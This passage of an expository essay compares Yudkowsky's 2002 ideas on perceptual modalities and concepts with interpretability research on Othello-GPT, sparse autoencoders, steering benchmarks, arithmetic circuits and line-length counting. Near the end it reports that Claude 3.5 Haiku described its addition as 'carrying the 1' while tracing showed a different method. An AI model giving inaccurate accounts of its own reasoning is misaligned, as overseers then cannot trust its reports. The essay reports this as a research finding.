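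Liu's team used only probes and simulated one planet at a time, so they did not show that the network relies on the forces. Still, their result supports a detail of Yudkowsky's 2002 plan, in which the billiard-ball modality would start from the true positions in the simulation. Positions in that form turned out to matter a great deal. The team also limited the network's memory, but they did not write a feature for force.

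### A board that the network never saw

For board games, the best-studied network plays Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue such lists with legal moves. Each token stood for a square, and the network received neither a picture of the board nor the rules.

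Non-linear probes could read the board from the network's activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that their error rate was 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. Linear probes did badly until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. With the new labels, linear probes were right more than 99% of the time from the end of the fourth layer, according to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

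These labels capture an invariant of the kind Yudkowsky wanted. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the same squares are still legal moves. The network had learned categories that suited its task rather than the spectator's categories that the researchers had looked for.

The network also uses this information to predict moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers can change a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a direction to the activations, after which the predicted moves fit the altered board. The same direction can be used to detect a disc and to set one in the network's representation of the board. Yudkowsky required this of a feature detector and its controller, and it is the clearest counterpart to that pair in these studies.

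A network that represents the board may not be able to use that representation for anything else. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label and trained networks on a few examples. A network organised around boards should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708. When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, the results were often wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. Many boards allow the same moves, and the original training never required the networks to tell such boards apart. A modality, by comparison, is supposed to supply features that the rest of the mind can put to new uses.

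AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, receives the board directly, so it has less to reconstruct. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Lisa Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that people did not already have. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, and then did better on similar positions. Some of what AlphaZero learned was therefore useful to people, although much of it concerned plans rather than perception.

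### The same program in different words

For code, Yudkowsky asked what features would let a machine perceive the recursive and iterative Fibonacci programs as the same. Testing a current model on that pair would reveal little, because both programs appear in many textbooks. Researchers instead take less familiar programs, rewrite them without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables, and test whether a model can still handle them.

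*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (June 2025) reported that even simple rewrites made leading models much worse at judging whether two programs were equivalent. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested an easier task, predicting a program's output. Most models remained accurate on rewritten programs, but a few did not, including some of the most advanced. By October 2026, the strongest models in *SCRBench* (2026) judged equivalence almost perfectly, while weaker ones got worse as the number of rewrites grew.

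Perception shouldn't get worse in this way. A pawn turned in ten small steps is as easy to recognise as one turned all at once, because sight corrects for the angle. A model that checks changes one by one can make an error on each. If it were right about each change 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would be right about all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). So the weaker models do not seem to perceive the algorithm beneath the text.

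The near-perfect scores of the strongest models are harder to interpret. *SCRBench* points out that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that a model understands what each rewrite does, so the benchmark also requires models to identify which one changed the program's behaviour. Suppose someone changes the Fibonacci loop to return b instead of a, so it gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 when it should give 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. A model might call the two programs different just because they look different, but it has to understand more to find the faulty line.

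Even then, a reasoning model may have found the line by working through both programs in its chain of thought. Yudkowsky assigned that kind of analysis to deliberation. These tests score only answers, so they don't show whether a model has a modality for code. To find one, researchers would have to check whether equivalent programs produce similar features in the model's activations before it writes anything.

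*SemRep* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains a model on meaning-preserving rewrites. People choose which changes should make no difference, and the network learns features that those changes don't affect.

### What text can supply

Critics of language models have revived Harnad's argument about the student with only a dictionary. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks and cannot help. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between language and what speakers intend to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They concluded that no system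 can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

Current models can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them. This weakens the example but not the definition. A better reply is that the relations among words preserve much of the structure of the world. Othello-GPT, for example, reconstructs the board even though its tokens are as arbitrary as G0025.

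Othello also shows what such relations leave out. Rotating the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it in either diagonal leaves the rules and starting position unchanged. The lists of moves therefore fit four layouts equally well, and no amount of text could settle which is the real one. But if someone pointed to any square off the diagonals and named it, the names of all the others would follow. A system trained on text may thus lack a real connection to the world but need only a little outside help to make one.

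How much help it needs depends on the subject. Besides the rough map of colours, text can supply a map of places. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that probes can read approximate locations from a model's activations. Touch and movement are harder to learn from text. Qihui Xu and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings agreed well on qualities such as how pleasant something is, less on how people sense it, and least on which parts of the body they use with it. Models that had also learned from pictures were closer to people on visual qualities. This is roughly the pattern that the grounding argument predicts, since people seldom write down details such as how far a hand has to open to hold a cup.

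A prompt can bring out some of the sensory information that a model has. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that adding cues such as "see" or "hear" made a model's vectors more similar to those of networks trained on pictures or sound. A single word adds no information about the scene, so the extra similarity must come from what the model had already learned. The match with sound networks was weaker, perhaps because these networks register rhythm and timbre, which are hard to put into words. The match was much closer when the sound network had been trained with verbal labels. According to the paper, such cues may also lead a model to invent details. That is a fault in a factual description, but Yudkowsky's feature controllers would also have to supply missing details whenever a mind imagined something.

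### Needing structure and having to write it

These studies let us separate two claims that Yudkowsky made about modalities. The first is that a mind needs structure like that of perception. The orbit transformer shows that a network can predict one thing extremely well without features that apply elsewhere. Such features matter when something else has to build on them, which is why Yudkowsky wanted modalities. Vafa and colleagues found that the more a network tended to treat identical boards alike and different boards differently, the better it learned new tasks about the board. This favours his claim, though it is only a correlation among a handful of networks.

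His other claim was that programmers must write this structure, and the evidence is mostly against him. Training could find many of the features, and nobody wrote a detector for Othello discs or for objects that persist behind a screen. Designers still had to decide what reached the network's equivalent of rods and cones, including whether coordinates arrived as numbers and how far back the input went. These decisions affected what the networks could learn, as did the choice of training videos. When Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, it scored almost at chance.

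This approach remains weak on collisions, solidity and code. Some researchers build the structure in instead. ADEPT, a 2019 system cited in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), is designed to keep a probabilistic record of each hidden object, much as Yudkowsky's programmers might have done. The failures of trained networks would support his plan only if systems like ADEPT did better on the same realistic scenes.

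## Whether learned features do the work of concepts

Researchers often call the feature directions inside a language model its "concepts". Yudkowsky's three requirements for a concept kernel can test whether that name fits. The same pattern must both recognise and alter imagery, have enough internal structure to combine with others, and be feasible to learn from experience. A language model's closest equivalent to imagery is its activation vectors, and changes to them affect the text it writes.

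### Directions and superposition

Much of this research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent each meaningful property as a direction in activation space. If so, the same direction could serve both to detect a property and to produce it.

Suppose that activation vectors have only three entries, and that "made of glass" has the direction g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The activation for some object is x = (4, −3, 1), and its dot product with g is zero:

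x · g = 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0

The network does not represent the object as glass. Adding 5g, which is (3, 4, 0), gives (7, 1, 1), whose dot product with g is 5, so later layers should now treat the object as glass. Suppose "has fallen" has the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), perpendicular to g. Its dot product with the activation is 5 both before and after the change, so the representation gains "glass" without losing "has fallen", as with the imagined red lemon.

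A three-dimensional space has only three mutually perpendicular directions, and even several thousand would be too few for everything a language model represents. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks fit in more features by using nearly perpendicular directions. As a simplified illustration, three directions can lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, where any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only the correct one. But if A and B are both present with strength 1, both readings are 0.5, half the true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

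Interference is much weaker in larger spaces. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 (1/√4,000). Training also seems to help. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simplified model of how concepts generate text to explain why unrelated concepts often end up nearly perpendicular.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

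Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders to study Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Each autoencoder has two parts. The encoder gives each feature i a strength, which is zero unless the activation x matches that feature well enough:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant vector c:

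x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the total strength of the active features, and the constant λ sets its weight. Multiplying each strength by the length of its feature's direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

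The penalty pushes the autoencoder toward short descriptions. Suppose an activation is (3, 4). Two features along the axes, with strengths 3 and 4, rebuild it exactly at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 also rebuilds it exactly, but at a penalty of 5λ. If activations often point in that direction, the autoencoder will tend to learn a feature for it.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving nearly 12 million that were.

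### The bridge and the misspelled variable

The best-known of these features concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge. The team also tested the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every one. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

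The Golden Gate Bridge feature is less specific at weaker activations, which also occur for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues thought the weak activations mattered less because the strong ones have the most effect on what the model does. They also suggested that activation strength might reflect how central an example is, or how confident the network is, but could not rule out a flaw in the autoencoder.

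To test whether the feature controlled the model's output, the team fixed its strength at ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature does affect the output in a way that matches its label. But as an example of imposition, this is closer to the flat red patch than to the red lemon, because the concept replaced the subject instead of altering one aspect of it.

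*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a better example, a feature for errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on other mistakes, such as division by zero. When the researchers raised its strength on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on the program with the misspelling, the model predicted the output the corrected program would have given. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the program without the mistake. One property changed while the rest of the program kept its meaning, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by imposing a concept.

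### Whether detection and control coincide

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the same pattern works for both detection and steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four places in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instructions and being fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

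| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best at steering, but this tells us little about whether features work as concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that developers train these models to follow instructions. A prompt brings about the concept through the network's own processing, whereas the other methods intervene in that processing from outside.

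The results for the linear probe are more informative, because it detected concepts almost perfectly but hardly steered the model. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two entries, (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is how formal the text is. A probe with the direction (1, −1) measures s exactly, because n cancels out. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second entry, which carries only formality. Adding only the concept would require the direction (1, 0).

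The difference in means comes closer to that direction. It is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, so anything that varies equally in both groups tends to cancel out. Yudkowsky's calculation for "red" similarly averaged the colours of the keys. A sparse autoencoder instead avoids the problem by learning separate directions for detecting and producing each feature. Such a feature is a linked pair of patterns, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a single kernel to do both.

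The direction trained for both tasks shows that one pattern can do fairly well at each if training rewards both. That training also made texts containing the concept more probable, so it did not simply reward the equivalent of a flat red patch.

Some of the weak steering may arise because features have different roles within a network. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished input features, which track the words that activate them, from output features, which make particular words more likely. They multiplied each feature's direction by the network's final matrix to find the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. A feature gets a high input score if the tokens that activate it are on that list, and a high output score if strengthening it makes tokens on the list more likely after a neutral prompt.

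Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. An early feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but strengthening it did nothing useful and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Even features with high scores on both often produced the word that usually comes next, such as "lenses" after "contact".

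Steering improved when Arad and colleagues used only features with high output scores. At one layer of the larger Gemma model, this filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, and at the other layer it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. AxBench had reported 0.191 at the first layer, where Arad and colleagues got 0.293 by repeating its test without the filter, so the filter explains only part of the improvement over AxBench's result.

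Their split may also be less sharp for abstract concepts, because both scores depend on lists of individual tokens. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, and Anthropic had found the code-error feature in the middle of its network. No short list of words could capture what that feature detects or changes.

Jørgensen and Hansen found better agreement between detection and control. They labelled features by comparing them with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on online forum posts, and kept the 50 best matches in each case. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as a light form of retraining, though less well overall than prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference, so features that matched a topic well usually also produced it. Because the study kept only the best matches, it shows that many features both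 detect a topic and produce it, but not that most do.

For some concepts, then, a language model has the required pattern that works for both reading and writing. For others, it seems to use one direction in the early layers to read a word and another in the late layers to write it, and the layers in between must connect the two.

### Splitting, absorption and random dictionaries

Yudkowsky also wanted concepts with separable parts, but the features researchers find depend partly on the autoencoder's size. A feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature was nearly enough to identify words beginning with N, but a second noticeably improved the result for L. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that neighbouring features like these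 can matter for steering a model. Features whose directions resembled a probe's steered about equally well, so picking only those with the highest statistical scores misses useful ones.

Absorption is a more serious fault. A feature for "begins with L" may not activate on "lion" because the feature for "lion" already represents the first letter. The training penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the letter and one for the animal. Two separate features describe it at a penalty of 2λ, while one combined feature incurs only √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ. Wider and sparser autoencoders showed more absorption.

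A concept that leaves out an obvious member would be a poor one, but the gap here is in the autoencoder's description of the network. The network may still represent the first letter of "lion" well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong set of directions. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

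They then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parameters at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how easily their features could be interpreted, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on making targeted changes, compared with 0.72. The close scores are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they seem, because one version let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, so the learned part could be three-quarters as large as the random part. Still, a list of well-labelled features is poor evidence that the network itself represents the world in those categories. The evidence from difference in means and from jointly trained directions doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

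### Trees and rings

Other researchers have studied how concepts are arranged relative to each other inside models. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a contrast such as male and female corresponds to a direction, and a category with several members corresponds to a shape with a member at each corner, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Kiho Park and colleagues, whose work *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) also discusses, report that perpendicular directions encode hierarchy.

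Suppose "bird" is (1, 1, 0) and "fish" is (1, −1, 0), where the first entry stands for "animal". Changing a bird into a fish alters only the second entry, so the result is still an animal. The third entry can distinguish kinds of bird, with a robin at (1, 1, 0.5) and a penguin at (1, 1, −0.5).

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that this tree-like arrangement arises from how often words appear near one another. Words for animals share many neighbouring words, and words for birds share some additional ones. The vectors vary most along directions that separate broad categories, and vary less along those that separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in language models, and it doesn't require the directions to be exactly perpendicular. The relation "a bird is an animal", which programmers had to enter by hand in semantic networks,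 comes here from the statistics of text.

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, represent the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes four days after Friday. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so moving forward four days means turning about 206 degrees, past Sunday to Tuesday. On a single line, the step that leads from each day to the next would not lead from Sunday back to Monday.

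That study also concluded that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between two days could mean a time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this by steering a model that had to predict an hour after text such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Mentioning a time shifted the day's vector slightly around the circle, but the model didn't appear to use that shift. It appeared to use a separate direction outside the circle's plane instead. Steering along that direction by the same amount moved the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

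The network thus represents the day and the hour as separate facets of one moment, and researchers can change one without changing the other. This is the best evidence here for the internal structure Yudkowsky wanted, but it does not show that a network can adapt those facets when two concepts conflict, as "triangular" and "light bulb" do.

### Human-like categories

Some of these arrangements resemble human ones. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), language models inferred concepts from the surrounding text. Their representations became more alike across contexts, predicted people's judgments about the concepts, and matched patterns of brain activity. The paper concludes that language alone can teach important aspects of human concepts. That conclusion is safest for concepts that people describe well in words, since models' ratings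 of words agree least with people's on bodily movement. However, two systems can agree on which concepts are similar without using them in the same way.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how people and language models balance compression against meaning. A category saves memory by ignoring differences among its members. Suppose robins, sparrows, pigeons and penguins score 2, 1, 3 and 10 on some measure. Storing only the average, 4, takes one number instead of four but no longer shows that penguins are unusual. A system can therefore sort birds from fish correctly and still lose the information that makes a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. According to the paper, its measures capture this trade-off but not every aspect of human abstraction.

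Even if a model reproduced human typicality, that would be weak evidence for a concept kernel. The dot product of a vector with a direction varies by degree, so a network will rank some members of a category above others whether or not it uses that ranking. Rosch's warning about prototype effects in people also applies to models.

### How a network learns a concept

A trained transformer has no separate search for clusters or matching concepts, a step Yudkowsky expected to take up much of an AI's computation. Reading a feature direction takes one dot product, which is part of the matrix multiplication each layer already performs. Most of the computation happens beforehand, during training on trillions of tokens, and no programmer has to arrange microtasks in order of difficulty.

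Researchers can then extract a usable direction with very little data and computation. AxBench used 144 short texts for each concept, half with the concept and half without, and the difference-in-means method requires little more than calculating two averages. This works only because the network already represents the relevant property in a simple form, much as a modality does for "red".

Transformers therefore meet the demand for feasible learning, but through a different process from the one in the paper. DGI would detect after a few successes that the keys were red, then store the concept permanently. A transformer needs a lot of data to change its weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. It can infer a new concept from examples in its current text, but it loses the concept when that text is gone, unless a developer trains it further or a harness saves a note.

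## Number and arithmetic as a test case

Yudkowsky made two claims about number that researchers can check on trained networks. He claimed that a system with no process beneath the visible numbers has to store sums in an enormous table. He also claimed that a concept of "five" built from simpler parts would carry over to new kinds of things, while a counter written by programmers would not. Language models learned to add by predicting text, and nobody gave them a table or a procedure.

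GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 361, so it can use the digits of 36 only if training has encoded them in that token's vector.

### Adding by turning dials

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J and two other models add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities describe most of what the network uses from the vector for a number a. These are a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T, where T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. They call the shape a helix because, as a increases, its position moves along a line while going round the dials.

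To add two numbers this way, the network has to add their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Dial (T) | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The other dials are useful because neighbouring numbers on the last dial are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96, whereas on the dial for 10 they are 36° apart. The line is useful too, because it separates 95 from 195.

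The network has cosines and sines rather than angles, so it would need the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the dial for 10, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). The identities give (−1, 0), which is halfway round the dial, at 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

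To test whether the network uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum and replaced the first number's vector with the helix calculated for a different number. This moved the output towards the new sum almost as strongly as inserting that number's entire vector (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale). But they could not find the step that multiplies the cosines and sines, so the network's use of the trigonometric identities remains a guess. The helix also explained less about some other tasks, such as whole-number division. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, compared with 98% for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that also has the helix.

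### A rough size and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable imitation of the network's feed-forward blocks, made of 30 million features, and followed which features activated which. They tested the main links by changing features in the original network. They found two parallel paths for the sum.

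1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. On the first path, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates one for "the sum is near 92".
3. On the second path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
4. The two results together favour 95, which is 3 away from 92, while the next candidate, 85, is 7 away.

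Nothing is carried from one column to the next. The rough estimate already includes whatever the last digits add to the total.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the match in the first result may be partly luck. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

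In both studies, the networks keep size and last digit apart and work on both at once. The dial for 10 plays the same role as the last-digit path, and the line and the dial for 100 can supply the size. The account of GPT-J leaves out how the two numbers are combined, while in Haiku this step looks like a small memorised table, with entries such as 6 + 9.

Anthropic's researchers explain why some intermediate step is unavoidable. A unit in a feed-forward block adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a unit is meant to detect sums of 5, so it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two cases use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must also add up to a positive number. At least one of those totals is therefore positive, and the unit is active for a pair that doesn't sum to 5. Stored entries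 and multiplied cosines both avoid this problem, and different models may use different ones.

### A bag of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J and three other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and their conclusion seems to contradict the dials. They found that about 200 neurons (the units inside the feed-forward blocks) per layer in the second half of the network were enough for most of the arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One in Llama 3 8B, for instance, was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. The researchers called this collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

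An invented example shows how such rules could add 36 and 59. One neuron adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99, a second to every odd answer, and a third to every answer that ends in 5. Only 95 gets three points. If the third neuron fails to respond, 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99 tie with two points each.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer. Problems the model got wrong had enough relevant neurons, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less than on problems it got right. In another model, Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training and did not replace an earlier method.

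The dials and the rules are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. For example, a neuron's input might be the cosine of 36° × (sum − 5), which is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron uses the dial for 10 to follow the rule "the sum ends in 5". When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the dials and the line, the model kept about three-quarters of its performance. The rest may come from rules that don't use the dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the dials could be one method among several, especially in Llama.

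### Where the procedure carries over

The last-digit feature for 6 + 9 in Haiku is useful in many more contexts than Yudkowsky expected a built-in counter to be. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 because the journal's volumes are numbered from a base year of 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998, so the network uses the feature there.

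The result of an addition can also serve as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the addition features help produce 27 instead.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B for hours, days and months. To find the day four days after Friday, the model seems to do ordinary decimal addition, 5 + 4 = 9, and then convert 9 into the second day, Tuesday, rather than move around the circle of weekdays directly. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons that serve all three kinds of problem. They studied only this model and only problems that involve addition. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer trained on sums that wrap round like a clock used much the same circuit for a sum written in different formats.

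These are good examples of transfer, but what transfers is made of several parts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the term "addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism, while researchers find several that interact. The paper still counts this kind of organisation as the sort of evidence that could justify saying a model understands addition.

### Counting the characters in a line

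Addition starts from numbers that are already in the text, whereas Yudkowsky's "five" had to come from a group of things. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a case of real counting. In old emails and scanned articles, lines break at a fixed width, so a model trained on such text has to predict when the next word will not fit. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the line has to break first. To predict this, the model has to keep a running total of the lengths of its tokens.

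Haiku represents this total as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count rises, much as animals' sense of number becomes less precise for larger quantities.

A second curve represents the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that their dot product is large only when the difference between the two values falls in a certain range. Several heads with different ranges together estimate how many characters are left. The network represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

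Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count with the value for a different position, and the model changed its prediction of where the line would break. When they removed the six dimensions, its predictions got much worse only where a line break came next.

This counter resembles the built-in detector in the 2002 paper more than the learned concept. It estimates a quantity directly, with a typical error of about five characters when read by a probe, and does not match things one-to-one. A person who can match pegs to holes can also match shoes to feet, but nothing in the line-length mechanism would let it count groups of lines. Similar curves also appear for other ordered quantities, but this may only mean that a curve is an efficient way to store a scale. A shared shape does not make the character counter usable for counting balls in a picture.

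### Between a table and an adder

The learned procedure for addition splits a sum into size and last digit, unlike either the full table or the binary adder that Yudkowsky contrasted with it. A rough calculation shows how many table entries this split can save. Suppose a network sorts the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 bands, each five wide, which gives 400 pairs of bands. Adding 35–39 to 55–59 gives a sum from 90 to 98, so if the last digit is 5, the sum is 95. The same works for every pair of bands, because nine consecutive numbers never include two with the same last digit. With 100 more entries for the pairs of last digits, 500 entries cover all 10,000 sums.

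For numbers up to 999, the same scheme needs 40,100 entries, while a binary adder still needs only eight cases. Dials would scale better, since each extra digit requires only one more dial. How close a network comes to having a true adder therefore depends on the step that nobody has isolated in GPT-J. Models that split numbers into single digits, as Gemma 2 does, need an additional step to combine the digits.

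This favours Yudkowsky's first claim in one respect, because networks that add fairly well have developed structure beneath the visible numbers instead of treating 36 as an opaque token. But some of that structure consists of memorised entries, and he did not consider a procedure that combines small tables with more general parts.

The evidence supports his second claim less well. He expected a system to have access to content it had learned for itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The tracing showed the same two parallel paths as before, with no carrying. This is a single example, but a plausible explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain the school method, and learned to add in one pass by being trained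 to predict numbers correctly.

Yudkowsky had warned only about opacity in hand-made content. Haiku learned addition through its own training, but the running model cannot change the entry for 6 + 9 and evidently did not describe it correctly. People cannot inspect how they remember that 6 + 9 is 15 either, but they can follow the school method on paper and adapt it, for example to another number base. Haiku's arithmetic is opaque in roughly the way Yudkowsky feared, but it isn't isolated, because the network uses the same features for dates, tables and the middle steps of longer problems.

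## Whether networks combine concepts in an internal workspace

In Yudkowsky's theory, a thought has to specify which concept acts on which. Feature directions cannot do this by themselves. Suppose that a network described a scene by adding up the directions for everything in it. Then

red + lamp + blue + cup = blue + lamp + red + cup

and a red lamp beside a blue cup would look the same to the network as a blue lamp beside a red cup. A transformer has a separate vector for each position in the text, which helps, but it still needs some way to connect "red" with "lamp".

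### The systematicity debate

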